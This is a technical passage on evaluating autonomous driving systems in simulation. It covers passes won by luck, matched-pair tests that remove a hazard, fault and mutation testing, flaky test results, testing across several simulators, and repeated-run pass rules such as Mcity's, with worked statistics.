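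| The car must slow or stop for something unfamiliar | An animal crosses the road | 7.2% |
| The car should ignore the change | A construction site is beside the road | 4.4% |

The construction sites show most clearly that a vehicle can pass by responding to something other than the hazard. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33.15 to 0. SimLingo depended less on the sign, and its score fell from 75.74 to 56.12. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the large warning sign, even though it receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator. The construction site still blocked the lane in both tests. TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 had evidently learned to change lanes in response to a sign or a row of cones, without checking whether the lane was clear.

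PlanT 2.0 also reacted to these cues when there was no hazard. It swerved to avoid a construction site that wasn't in its way, and a mailbox on the centre line where a cone might have stood.

Relying on signs and cones isn't a fault in itself, since human drivers use them too, but TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 had no working alternative when the cue was missing. The 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, so each fall to zero is based on only a few routes. Two of the weaker systems, UniAD and ORION, scored higher when the obstacles to steer round were unfamiliar, though UniAD's scores were very low on both sets.

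In another class, Gerstenecker and colleagues parked cars at unusual angles. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often detected the parked car but assigned it the angle that parked cars normally have in CARLA. They could still drive round it because the error happened not to matter for the path they took. A detection check that compares only type and position would probably count these cars as detected, even though the ADS wrongly estimated how far they stuck out into the lane.

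Similar errors could lead to collisions in other scenarios. When pedestrians walked along the road ahead, SimLingo's text often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. The system slowed down, which would have been enough to pass the test if the pedestrians had kept moving. But they sometimes paused, and SimLingo collided in 87% of these cases.

Detecting a hazard didn't guarantee a pass either. On one fully blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way but planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle.

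Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, because CARLA is only partly realistic. Newer systems score higher but still depend on familiar details. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *BLUE* that the best learned system, BridgeDrive, succeeded on 95.0% of standard routes and 75.0% of changed ones, a relative fall of 21.1%.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a separate safety layer to existing systems, including BridgeDrive, which nearly eliminated their collisions with pedestrians and animals. When the layer found no safe way around an obstacle, the car stopped. An oracle that checked only for collisions would have passed those runs even though the car hadn't completed the route.

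A system that succeeds on both routes of a pair may still be responding to some other cue that the researchers left in place. A more direct test is to remove the hazard and see whether the driving changes.

### The share of passes without detection

A short formula shows how much luck a pass rate can contain. Let d be the chance that the ADS detects the hazard in time, a the chance that the vehicle avoids a hazard it has detected, and l the chance that it avoids one it hasn't. The vehicle passes with detection in a share da of all runs, and without detection in a share (1 − d)l. The probability that a given pass was undetected is therefore

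(1 − d)l / (da + (1 − d)l)

Suppose two developers test different systems on the pedestrian scenario, the first with values of D between 20 and 40 m and the second with values between 20 and 100 m. If each system continues at 12 m/s when it fails to detect the pedestrian, and is equally likely to fail at any distance, l is 0.6 in the first test and 0.9 in the second, as calculated above. Both systems avoid 99% of the pedestrians they detect.

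| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection, d | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of avoidance if detected, a | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance of avoidance if not detected, l | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Passes with detection per 1,000 runs | 891 | 495 |
| Passes without detection per 1,000 runs | 60 | 450 |
| Pass rate | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Share of passes without detection | 6% | 48% |

The pass rates are almost the same, but system B misses half of all pedestrians. Nobody could tell this from the pass rates alone, because many combinations of d, a and l produce the same rate. A tester with access to the object list can count the two kinds of pass directly.

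The formula slightly understates the role of luck. A vehicle may detect a pedestrian, respond badly and still avoid hitting them because they have already crossed. The formula counts this as a pass with detection.

The value of l also depends on which hazards the ADS misses. If it misses mainly distant pedestrians, who will have crossed before the car arrives, l is close to 1. If it misses mainly pedestrians who step out from behind a parked van just ahead, l is much lower. A blind vehicle's pass rate is therefore only a rough estimate of l for a real system.

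*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed version of this idea to estimate accident rates. In the model, the ADS detects a hazard on time, detects it late or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard can resolve itself, for example when a braking car ahead speeds up again, and a detected hazard can still end in an accident.

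Popov and colleagues used recordings of human driving to estimate how often cars have to brake. But they say that other values, such as the rate at which a correctly detected hazard leads to an accident, might be impossible to measure accurately, so they tried a range of values. Using the simpler formula to predict accidents raises a similar problem with a and l.

### Whether only the outcome matters

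One might object that the reason for a pass does not matter, because a pedestrian the car misses by luck is as safe as one it detects and avoids, and a system that is lucky often enough will have few accidents.

This is correct if the test conditions match those on the road. If pedestrians step out at distances spread evenly between 20 and 100 m, and the simulation is otherwise accurate, system B will avoid about 94.5% of them. Luck contributes as much to this rate as it would on the road, so a regulator who only wants to know how many collisions to expect doesn't need to know d.

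The objection fails when l changes. Suppose both systems start driving in a district where pedestrians step out between 20 and 30 m ahead. A blind vehicle collides at all distances up to 28 m, so l is 0.2. If d and a stay the same, system A's pass rate falls from 95.1% to 91.1%, while system B's falls from 94.5% to 59.5%. System A's collisions nearly double, and system B's increase more than sevenfold. In general, the pass rate changes by (1 − d) times the change in l, so a change in luck has a larger effect on a system that misses more hazards.

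A software update can have the same effect. At 5 m/s, l is 1 for D between 20 and 40 m, because even the blind vehicle always arrives after the pedestrian has crossed. With the same values of d and a, system A passes 99.1% of runs in this range and system B passes 99.5%. If an update then raises the speed to 12 m/s, system A passes 95.1% and system B only 79.5%. System B's perception has not changed, but a flaw hidden at the lower speed now causes collisions.

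Löwens and colleagues' system without cameras shows a similar pattern. In RealEngine, a closed-loop simulator, it scored 72.3 on ordinary scenes, compared with 88.2 for the original camera system. On tests with additional road users, which make it harder to avoid a collision by chance, it scored 28.1 and the camera system scored 53.8. A car that continued at constant velocity scored 36.3 on the same tests. These scores aren't pass rates, and RealEngine has only 14 ordinary scenes and 21 safety tests, but the score of the system without cameras fell further than that of the camera system.

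Test conditions seldom match the road closely, because testers include rare and difficult situations and traffic varies between cities and over time. The chance of detection can also change, for example in fog, so a vehicle that passes by detecting the hazard may still fail elsewhere. But a developer can measure how well the sensors work in fog and improve them, or stop the service when fog is forecast. A developer who relies on luck would have to predict when pedestrians will step out and how other drivers will react.

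## Removing the hazard to see whether behaviour changes

A tester who can't see inside an ADS can find out whether a hazard affected its driving by running the scenario again without the hazard. If the car brakes for a pedestrian, it should no longer brake when the pedestrian is removed. If it never detected the pedestrian, it will drive the same way in both runs.

### How a matched pair works

The two runs form a matched pair, which means that they are identical except for the hazard. The test has four steps:

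1. Run the scenario with the hazard and record the driving.
2. Remove the hazard and nothing else, so that the road, the weather, the other traffic and the car's starting speed stay the same.
3. Run the scenario again and measure how much the driving differs.
4. Repeat one of the runs unchanged to find out how much the driving varies anyway.

Suppose the pedestrian in the running example steps out 36 m ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s. A car that immediately detects the pedestrian stops after 2.5 s, having covered 18 m. Without the pedestrian, it covers 30 m in that time, a difference of 12 m. A blind car covers 30 m with or without the pedestrian. Both cars avoid a collision, but only the car that detects the pedestrian drives differently when the pedestrian is removed.

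At this distance, though, if the car drives the same way with the pedestrian removed, that doesn't prove it missed the pedestrian. The pedestrian will have crossed before the car arrives, so an attentive driver might not brake either. The result is clearer at distances where a car that didn't detect the pedestrian would hit them.

Whole runs can also drift apart for indirect reasons, because a car that brakes meets the rest of the traffic at different moments. Researchers often avoid this by comparing plans instead. They give the ADS the same input twice, once with the hazard and once without, and compare the trajectories it plans. Cercola and colleagues write the difference as

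Δₕ(e) = D( q(z(o₁, e)), q(z(o₀, e)) )

Here o₁ and o₀ are the sensor observations with and without the hazard h, and e is the car's own recent motion, which is the same in both. The network turns these inputs into an internal representation, z. Because the planner chooses partly at random, it can produce many trajectories from the same representation, and q describes how likely each one is. The divergence D is zero if the two sets of trajectories are the same and grows as they differ. A large Δ means the hazard strongly affects the plan.

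In practice, Cercola and colleagues use simpler substitutes for D, such as the change in how far the car plans to travel. They set no fixed threshold, but call the hazard's influence insufficient if the plan still hits the obstacle and the influence is small compared with that of another input known to matter.

### Three questions about a dangerous plan

If a plan runs into an obstacle, the cause could be in perception, in the planner or in the connection between them. Cercola and colleagues therefore ask three separate questions:

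- **Availability:** is the hazard represented inside the system?
- **Action-side sufficiency:** can the system produce a safe response?
- **Action authority:** does the hazard control the action?

They applied these questions to Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, using CARLA to place stationary obstacles in the car's lane, 8 to 30 m ahead. The main set had 144 scenes with an obstacle and 24 matching empty ones, and the model produced six trajectories for each scene. With an obstacle present, 58.1% of the trajectories entered its footprint, the area of road it occupies, and 65.0% did so at six new sites.

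The model's activations contained information about the hazard. A probe that read them separated scenes with an obstacle from empty ones with an AUC of 0.998. AUC, the "area under the curve", is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scene with an obstacle than to a randomly chosen empty one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Even so, the model's plans entered the obstacle's footprint in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 m away. Most of the trajectories at 8 m slowed almost to a stop, but too late.

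To find out whether the model could produce a safe response, the researchers intervened while it was planning, without retraining it. Alpamayo-1.5 starts each trajectory from random noise and refines it over several steps. At each step, the researchers pushed the trajectory back if it went past a safe stopping point, calculated from the obstacle's exact position and size. The share of trajectories entering the footprint fell from 58.1% to 14.5% in the main set and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new sites. All the remaining cases in the main set were at 8 m, where the car had no room to stop, so about a quarter of the original 58.1% reflects obstacles too close to avoid by braking.

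In 120 clips of real driving, removing the car's motion history changed the model's planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. In another test, turning a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead so that it stood across the lane raised the share of the model's written explanations that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 m.

The researchers also ran closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives, to find out whether the car would still collide if it could update its plan. When they placed a stationary car 40 m ahead in 24 scenes, frontal collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five. Repeating the unedited runs produced no comparable change. Without the matched runs, the researchers would have blamed the stationary car for collisions that happened anyway. At the moments that mattered,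 the moving car could have stopped by braking gently, at no more than 1.4 m/s².

The second closed-loop test used a car already in each recording, which either drove on, as it had in reality, or stopped. The ego vehicle touched the car in 16 of the 38 scenes when the car stopped, and in none when it drove on. In 14 scenes the ego vehicle didn't need to brake, usually because its path already cleared the stopped car. In the other 24, it slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the matched run but still touched the car in 13. When exact obstacle geometry guided the planner, it made contact in none.

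This test also shows how luck can inflate a pass rate. Of the 22 runs without contact, 11 came from scenes that didn't require braking. An oracle that checked only for contact would have passed all 22, twice as many as the evidence supports.

The steering was always on in these runs, so the result shows that the model can brake in time, but not that it can decide when to brake. Cercola and colleagues also tried to estimate the obstacle's presence and distance from the model's activations. This worked at new CARLA sites, where the best version reduced intrusion from 65.0% to 11.7%. The method didn't transfer to AlpaSim's images, and even after refitting, it had trouble distinguishing stopped cars from moving ones.

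A low intrusion score can also be misleading. In a stress test of another model, VaVAM, a single camera frame was repeated so that the input contained no motion. The intrusion score fell to zero only because the planned trajectories were too short to reach the obstacle. With normal input, VaVAM's plans entered the footprint much less often than Alpamayo-1.5's. Yet in closed loop the two models collided at the same rate, and VaVAM left the drivable surface in most runs.

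All the hazards in the study were synthetic, and the researchers fully diagnosed only Alpamayo-1.5. A third model, Senna, chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not a vehicle was stopped ahead. This resembles Alpamayo-1.5's failure but could have a different cause.

### Matched pairs from real scenes

Other researchers have made matched pairs by editing camera images from real drives, so the models don't have to drive in unfamiliar computer graphics. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car where the recorded vehicle would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later. It tested four vision-language-action models and two world-action models, which are built from video generators.

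Each model made one plan from images with an inserted object and another from the unedited images, and both plans were scored as if the object were there. The plan from the unedited images shows what would happen if the car ignored the object, so any improvement in the other plan comes from the model's response. For four of the six models, seeing the object raised the safety score by at most 5.6 percentage points under any condition. Alpamayo-1.5 did better on scenes from the kind of data it was trained on. Its largest improvement was 35.7 points, for a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe.

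An ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images, so poor visibility doesn't explain these results. Excluding cases in which even hard braking would have been too late made little difference. Brief extra training on edited scenes substantially improved one model, ReCogDrive, which suggests its original training data had too few emergencies.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed pedestrians from 246 real scenes and tested six driving systems. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of the pedestrian's recorded path. In only 15 of these (1.9%) did seeing the pedestrian move the plan by at least half a metre and add at least half a metre of clearance.

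The recorded car was stationary in most of these scenes, so the researchers gave the systems a speed of 4 or 8 m/s as input. This speed didn't always match the images, which could have weakened the systems' response. Yang and colleagues also compared plans over only 2.5 s, so they could have missed later braking. Alpamayo-1.5 stopped for the kerbside pedestrian in *VLADriveBench*, but it often failed to stop in the closed-loop tests by Cercola and colleagues.

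A change in the plan isn't enough to show that the system responded to the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues also darkened the images to look like night, which shouldn't change the correct plan. The darkening moved every system's plans further than removing the pedestrian did. Without this comparison, a system that is sensitive to any change in its images could appear to be responding to pedestrians.

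The change must also make the plan safer. In 121 cases, a plan at the recorded speed moved by at least half a metre and by more than it did after the lighting change. Clearance increased in 43 of these cases and decreased in 42. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted hazards into 3,181 real scenes and similarly found that a larger movement did not necessarily make a plan safer. Of the seven planners they tested, Impromptu VLA changed its trajectory most, by 2.20 m on average, but still entered the hazard area in 78.9% of scenes. ST-P3 moved its trajectory by 1.57 m and entered the hazard area slightly less often, in 78.1% of scenes.

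In the object-removal tests by Manalu and colleagues, the models' explanations adapted, but the planned path didn't always match the manoeuvre described in the new explanation. A tester who compared only the explanations would have overestimated how well the driving had adapted.

### Deleting the detection instead

The reverse test leaves the hazard in place and hides it from the planner. In an ADS made of separate modules, a tester can intercept the object list and delete the pedestrian from it. The pedestrian is still in the simulation, so the car can still hit them. If the run passes anyway, the scenario doesn't test whether the modules that produce the list can detect the pedestrian.

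The two tests answer different questions, and the table applies both to the pedestrian example.

| Original run | Pedestrian removed | Detection deleted | Reason for the original pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stops for a pedestrian at 24 m | Car drives on | Car collides | The car needed to detect the pedestrian, and did |
| Car stops for a pedestrian at 36 m | Car drives on | Car drives on and passes | The car detected the pedestrian but would have passed anyway |
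| Blind car passes a pedestrian at 36 m | No change | No change | The pedestrian had already crossed |
| Car with a separate backup sensor stops for a pedestrian at 24 m | Car drives on | Car still stops | Either sensor was enough |

Deleting the detection in many scenarios also gives an estimate of l, defined in the previous section as the chance that a vehicle avoids a hazard it hasn't detected. The estimate assumes that the ADS misses the hazard completely and is equally likely to miss it in any of the scenarios.

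A tester can measure how much detection delay a scenario tolerates by deleting the detection for a limited time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 24 m ahead and the ADS would normally detect them at once. If the tester deletes the detection for the first 0.6 s, the car brakes late but the pedestrian just gets clear, whereas with 0.7 s the car hits them at about 5 m/s. A pass is therefore evidence that the ADS detected the pedestrian within about 0.7 s, but not that it detected them immediately.

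End-to-end systems may have no object list to edit, so the tester has to change the images. Theodoridis and colleagues, for example, took the plans a system made from unedited images and scored them against an inserted object. Löwens and colleagues went further and built a system without cameras. Its collision score on NAVSIM, where 100 is perfect, was 98.3, compared with 99.0 for the original with cameras. Even without the stored data from earlier drives, it scored 96.1. A high collision score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a system detects the traffic around it.

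### Fault injection

Deleting a detection is a form of fault injection, in which engineers introduce an error to see how a system responds. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car crossing a one-way street on which five other cars had right of way. They altered the positions that the control software received, for example by removing a car, adding one that didn't exist or delaying the information. They ran 8,695 simulations without these faults and 9,661 with them.

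About 1% of the fault-free runs ended in a collision. Missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, where the odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without. In some of the collision-free runs with this fault, the car could still detect objects, because the faults weren't always active. Depending on the settings, the software decided once per run or in every processing cycle whether to apply the fault, with a probability between 1% and 50%.

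Faults that hid a car or inserted a false copy of it multiplied the odds of a collision by 6.1 for the first car and 5.0 for the second. For the third car, they reduced the odds to about a quarter of the level without faults. These figures combine hidden and false cars, so they don't isolate the effect of missed detections. But they suggest that a pass in this scenario is weak evidence that the ADS detects the third car. The researchers expect that different starting positions or speeds would change the result.

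Some faults made driving worse without causing significantly more collisions. When the software misjudged every car's distance from the junction, the average minimum distance to another car fell from 8.62 m to 7.10 m, but the increase in collisions was too small to distinguish from chance. The tests used a simple control program and started from positions supplied by the simulator, so they measured how control responds to bad information, not how often real sensors produce it.

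### Mutation testing

Fault injection can check the tests as well as the vehicle. In mutation testing, software engineers make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small deliberate fault, and run the tests on all of them. A test "kills" a mutant if it gives a different result for the mutant than for the original program. If a mutant survives every test, the tests may be unable to catch that kind of fault.

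Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposes mutating the messages between an autonomous driving system's modules instead of its code. For example, one mutation might remove an obstacle from the object list between the second and third seconds of a run. To keep the faults realistic, Shin would derive them from a formal analysis of how the modules' interactions could cause an accident.

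Under the proposal, a test weakly kills a mutant if the fault changes the steering, throttle or braking but not the safety outcome. It strongly kills the mutant if the fault also makes the vehicle break a safety rule that the original vehicle obeyed. In the table above, deleting the detection at 24 m gives a strong kill for the car without a backup sensor. Deleting it at 36 m gives only a weak kill, because the car no longer brakes but still passes. A set of tests that only weakly kills mutants that miss pedestrians would let an ADS pass without detecting them.

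Shin proposes treating a mutant as harmless if no test kills it even weakly. This works for a car with a backup sensor if its commands stay the same when the pedestrian disappears from the main object list. But an automated driving system that ignores pedestrians will also give the same commands, because it never used the detection. Removing the pedestrian from the simulation distinguishes the two, because only the car with the backup sensor will drive differently.

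Shin's paper proposes an idea but reports no experiments. In ordinary software, tests that catch simple artificial faults also tend to catch more complex real ones. Researchers have not yet established whether this is true for driving systems, where accidents often result from several modules interacting.

### What matched pairs can't settle

A difference between two runs may come from chance instead of the hazard. Foster and colleagues point out that CARLA's pedestrians can move differently even with the same random seed. Removing one pedestrian could also change the random numbers that control the others. Testers can run both versions many times and compare them with a statistical test, but this is slow, as the CARLA runs in Foster and colleagues' study averaged about 13 minutes each. Shin notes that the same randomness makes it hard to tell whether a test has killed a mutant.

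Removing a hazard also removes its side effects. If the car ahead brakes for a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian also removes the brake lights, and the ADS may have responded only to those. Theodoridis and colleagues inserted each object together with its shadow, so a model could have reacted to either. A tester can separate the causes with more paired runs, for example by removing the pedestrian but making the car ahead brake as before.

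Edited images can contain traces of the edit. After Yang and colleagues removed the pedestrians, a separate detector still found them in 8.5% of the images. The researchers also pasted the same kind of patch onto empty road and estimated that traces of the edit accounted for 5% to 17% of the change in the plans.

Finally, a matched pair may show no difference for a vehicle that is cautious everywhere. DiffusionDrive, one of the systems Yang and colleagues tested, planned to travel about half as far as the human driver had, so its plans rarely reached the pedestrian whether or not the pedestrian was visible. The researchers warn that DiffusionDrive is safe only while its plans stay short.

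The tester can move the hazard closer until even a slow car has to respond. In the running example, a pedestrian could step out 8 m ahead of a car travelling at 5 m/s, which has room to stop but would hit them if it didn't brake.

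## When the same test passes once and fails the next time

A matched pair is informative only if the tester knows how much the driving varies between runs with the same software and settings. A test that can pass on one such run and fail on another is called a flaky test.

*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) describes a CARLA scenario in which the ego vehicle and a red car meet at a four-way stop. Over ten runs of the same scenario, the ego vehicle sometimes crossed safely, sometimes ended up in a deadlock with the red car, and sometimes hit it. In the worst of these collisions, it also hit a motorcyclist. A tester who ran the scenario once might have recorded only the safe crossing.

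### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation comes from the ADS, for example from a planner that chooses its path partly at random. Timing can also cause variation in an ADS with no deliberate randomness. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input. But Apollo's modules run separately and send each other messages, and the planner uses the latest ones it has received. If a message arrives slightly late, the planner uses older information and may choose a different path.

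In one of their scenarios, the car usually stopped behind another car waiting at a red light. It avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs. In the other four, it pulled up beside the waiting car, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit the other car.

The simulator also adds variation. Rendering, physics and traffic control often run in parallel, and the order in which they finish can change between runs. Adding the same numbers in a different order can also change the total slightly, because computers round each result. A simulator that schedules events by the real clock instead of simulated time can behave differently on a slower machine. CARLA runs on a game engine, and game engines may be designed more for fast graphics than for repeatability. A tiny resulting shift in another car's position can determine whether it pulls ahead of the ego vehicle or stays behind.

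If a randomized planner causes a crash in one run out of five, the crash is evidence about the vehicle, because the same planner would drive the real car. A crash caused by a simulator bug is not evidence about the vehicle, but many cases are less clear. If the simulator moves another car by a few centimetres and the ADS then crashes, the simulator caused the shift, but a competent ADS should have coped with it. Late messages are also ambiguous, because an overloaded test computer may delay them more than the car's computer would.

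In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a follow-up to their 2025 study, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin recorded every sensor observation and driving command to find where two runs first differ. If the first difference is in an observation, the simulator caused it. If the observations are identical but the commands differ, the ADS caused it.

They applied this method to the end-to-end system TransFuser++ on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. All 220 runs differed from their repeats, and in 217 the first difference appeared within the first three observations, which suggests that it came from how CARLA sets up a scenario. The method identifies only the first cause, so once the inputs differ, it can't show whether the ADS added randomness later.

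### How often results change

In their 2025 study, Osikowicz and colleagues ran TransFuser++ ten times on each of 128 CARLA scenarios and counted infractions such as collisions and red-light violations. The counts differed between runs in 40 scenarios (31.3%). In the follow-up, which used a newer version of CARLA and Bench2Drive's routes, the counts differed in 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6%). The scenarios also changed between the studies, so the higher figure isn't evidence that CARLA became less repeatable.

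These shares include cases where the verdict might not change. In one cut-in scenario, the researchers show two runs that both end in a collision, one much more severe than the other. An oracle that fails any collision would fail both. But ten runs can also miss rare outcomes, so some scenarios that looked stable may not be.

Collisions with other vehicles and driving too slowly accounted for most of the variation. Collisions with pedestrians hardly varied. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, was far more repeatable, with different results in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. But its scenarios had no pedestrians, and the driving system was a small network that received simplified sensor data.

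Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, counted changes in the verdict itself. They ran each test ten times in one of two simulators, CARLA or BeamNG, and fixed the random seeds and other settings where they could. The table gives the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others. Each system had 1,000 tests except Transfuser, which had 100.

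| Simulator and driving system | Staying in lane | Keeping clear of other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 1% | 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 67% | 74% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot on an empty road | 1% | Not tested |

The last two rows come from the same simulator and autopilot, so a low rate on an easy task does not guarantee a low rate on a harder one. Amini and colleagues suggest that modular systems are less flaky because a conventional controller can correct small errors from the neural networks. The lane results fit this explanation, but Pylot's verdicts on other vehicles were no more stable than Transfuser's.

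Repeating tests also exposed more failures. When the researchers ran random tests once each, 19 showed Pylot getting too close to another vehicle. With ten runs each, the number rose to 66. This took ten times as much simulation, but the extra failures would otherwise have been recorded as passes.

### Running the test in another simulator

Repeating a test in one simulator can't reveal a fault that is present in every run. In the flakiest scenario of the 2025 study by Osikowicz and colleagues, a bug let the ego vehicle drive through a street barrier in all ten runs, but CARLA reported from zero to five collisions per run. A collision-only oracle would have passed the runs with no reported collisions.

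A tester can look for such faults by running the same scenario in a second simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) did this with lane-keeping systems in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. On one 70 m road with three bends, a system stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

The researchers call a failure valid if it occurs in all three simulators. When they searched for failures with a single simulator, an average of 47% were valid. Their method, MultiSim, runs each test in two simulators during the search and favours tests that give the same result in both. This raised the share to 70%.

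Agreement between simulators is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that a verdict is right. If only one simulator models tyre grip well, a failure that appears only in that simulator may be realistic. Two simulators can also agree on a wrong verdict because they simplify the same thing. A tester who rechecks only the failures won't discover which passes would have failed in another simulator.

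False passes are a particular risk when one of the simulators is much simpler. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compares detailed simulators with fast, simplified ones. In one scenario, the vehicle must make an emergency stop for a crossing pedestrian. The detailed simulator produces lidar data for the ADS to process, while the simple one supplies the pedestrian's exact position and so doesn't test detection.

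*SimFusion* trains a classifier to predict whether a simple simulator and a detailed one will agree on a scenario. It uses the simple simulator if agreement is likely and the detailed one otherwise. In the same testing time, this method found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in detailed simulation as using the detailed simulator alone. If the classifier wrongly predicts agreement, a false pass can go unchecked.

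### Three runs per case at Mcity

The University of Michigan's Mcity test centre has built repetition into its pass rule. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the centre's Behavioral Competency Test, which resembles a driving-licence exam. It covers 14 competencies, such as merging into a roundabout or responding to a car that cuts in.

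Each competency consists of many concrete scenarios, called cases. To choose the cut-in cases, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recordings of real traffic. They rated possible cases by how hard the ego vehicle must brake to avoid a collision, compared with how hard human drivers braked. They excluded trivial cases and cases that required harder braking than any recorded driver had managed, and they sampled high-risk cases more densely.

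The software runs each case three times, because both the vehicle and the test system can behave differently from run to run. A collision in any of the three runs fails the case, and one failed case fails the competency. In simulation, the open-source system Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 competencies.

| Competency | Cases | Collisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
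| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Left turn across traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle in the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |

Liu and colleagues describe the collision figures as percentages of cases, but some can only be percentages of runs. For example, 2.56% is 7 of 273 runs, but it doesn't match any whole number of the 91 cases. If every case had the same result in all three of its runs, the number of collisions would be a multiple of three. The counts for the left turn (7), the roundabout (8) and the oncoming vehicle (109) are not multiples of three, so each of these competencies must include at least one case that passed in one run and failed in another.

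Running a test three times catches more failures than running it once, but still misses many. If a case has probability p of a collision in each run, and the runs are independent, it passes all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A case with a 20% chance of collision passes all three runs with probability 0.8³, or 51%.

| Chance of collision per run | Passes 1 run | Passes 3 runs | Passes 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a collision |
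|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

Transfuser's runs took Amini and colleagues about 12 minutes each. At that speed, 59 runs of a single case would take almost 12 hours.

A whole competency is a stricter test than a single case because it combines many runs. If every roundabout run had a 5% chance of a collision, the vehicle would have a 0.2% chance of completing all 120 without one. But if only one of the 40 cases carries that risk, the other 39 can't reveal it, and the vehicle would still pass all three runs of that case 86% of the time.

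The rule also makes a competency harder to pass the more cases it has. A vehicle with a 1% chance of collision in every run would pass a 36-case competency 34% of the time and a 99-case one 5% of the time. Simulator faults also matter more. If the simulator wrongly reported a collision once in 1,000 runs, a perfect vehicle would fail the 99-case competency about a quarter of the time.

The opposite rule, which repeats a failed test and accepts a later pass, would be much worse. A vehicle that crashes in half its runs has an 88% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

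### Pass rates, sequential tests and small changes

A pass rate with a confidence interval gives more information than a single verdict. In the Apollo scenario with the waiting car, 4 of 20 runs ended in a collision, which gives an estimated collision rate of 20% and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44%. If the rate stayed the same over 200 runs, the interval would narrow to about 15% to 26%. A regulator could compare the interval with a tolerated rate, much as Myers and Saigol proposed for their risk-based rules. Reporting rates would also distinguish Mcity's left turn from its crossing pedestrian, which now receive the same verdict despite collision rates of 2.6% and 78.8%.

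Testers can save time by repeating a test only until the evidence is clear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for this purpose in the 1940s. The tester chooses an acceptable collision rate and an unacceptable one, and after each run updates a ratio that measures how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results.

Suppose the acceptable rate is 1%, the unacceptable rate is 10%, and the tester wants at most about a 5% chance of either error. The ratio starts at 1. A pass multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or 10/11, and a collision multiplies it by 0.10/0.01, or 10. The tester accepts the vehicle if the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it if the ratio reaches 19. With no collisions, the tester accepts the vehicle after 31 runs. With one collision, the vehicle needs 56 passes. Two collisions in the first two runs take the ratio to 100, so the tester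 rejects the vehicle.

Amini and colleagues saved time by training a classifier to predict, from a test's settings and first result, whether the test is flaky. Their software then repeated only the tests that looked flaky, up to ten times. For Pylot this took 3,631 simulations instead of 10,000, although the failures it found were slightly less extreme than those found by running every test ten times.

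Exact repeats are of little use in a deterministic simulator, because 59 runs will be 59 copies of the same run. Testers can instead make small changes, such as moving the pedestrian's starting point, changing the colour of the pedestrian's clothes or delaying the step-out by a fraction of a second. In the running example, a blind car at 12 m/s drives behind any pedestrian who steps out more than 28 m ahead. At 28.3 m, it passes the test in every exact repeat. If the tester varies that distance evenly by up to 1 m either way, the car hits the pedestrian in 35% of runs.

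Small changes to a scenario reveal a lucky pass only if the car barely passed. At 36 m, the blind car would still pass every time. The pass rate from these varied runs describes a group of similar scenarios rather than a single one, so the tester should report the range of changes with it.

### Repeats that share a cause

The arithmetic above assumes that runs are independent. Runs that use the same random seed may not be, since the seed determines the random choices that planners and simulated road users make. Unless something else varies, a second run with the same seed gives no new information.

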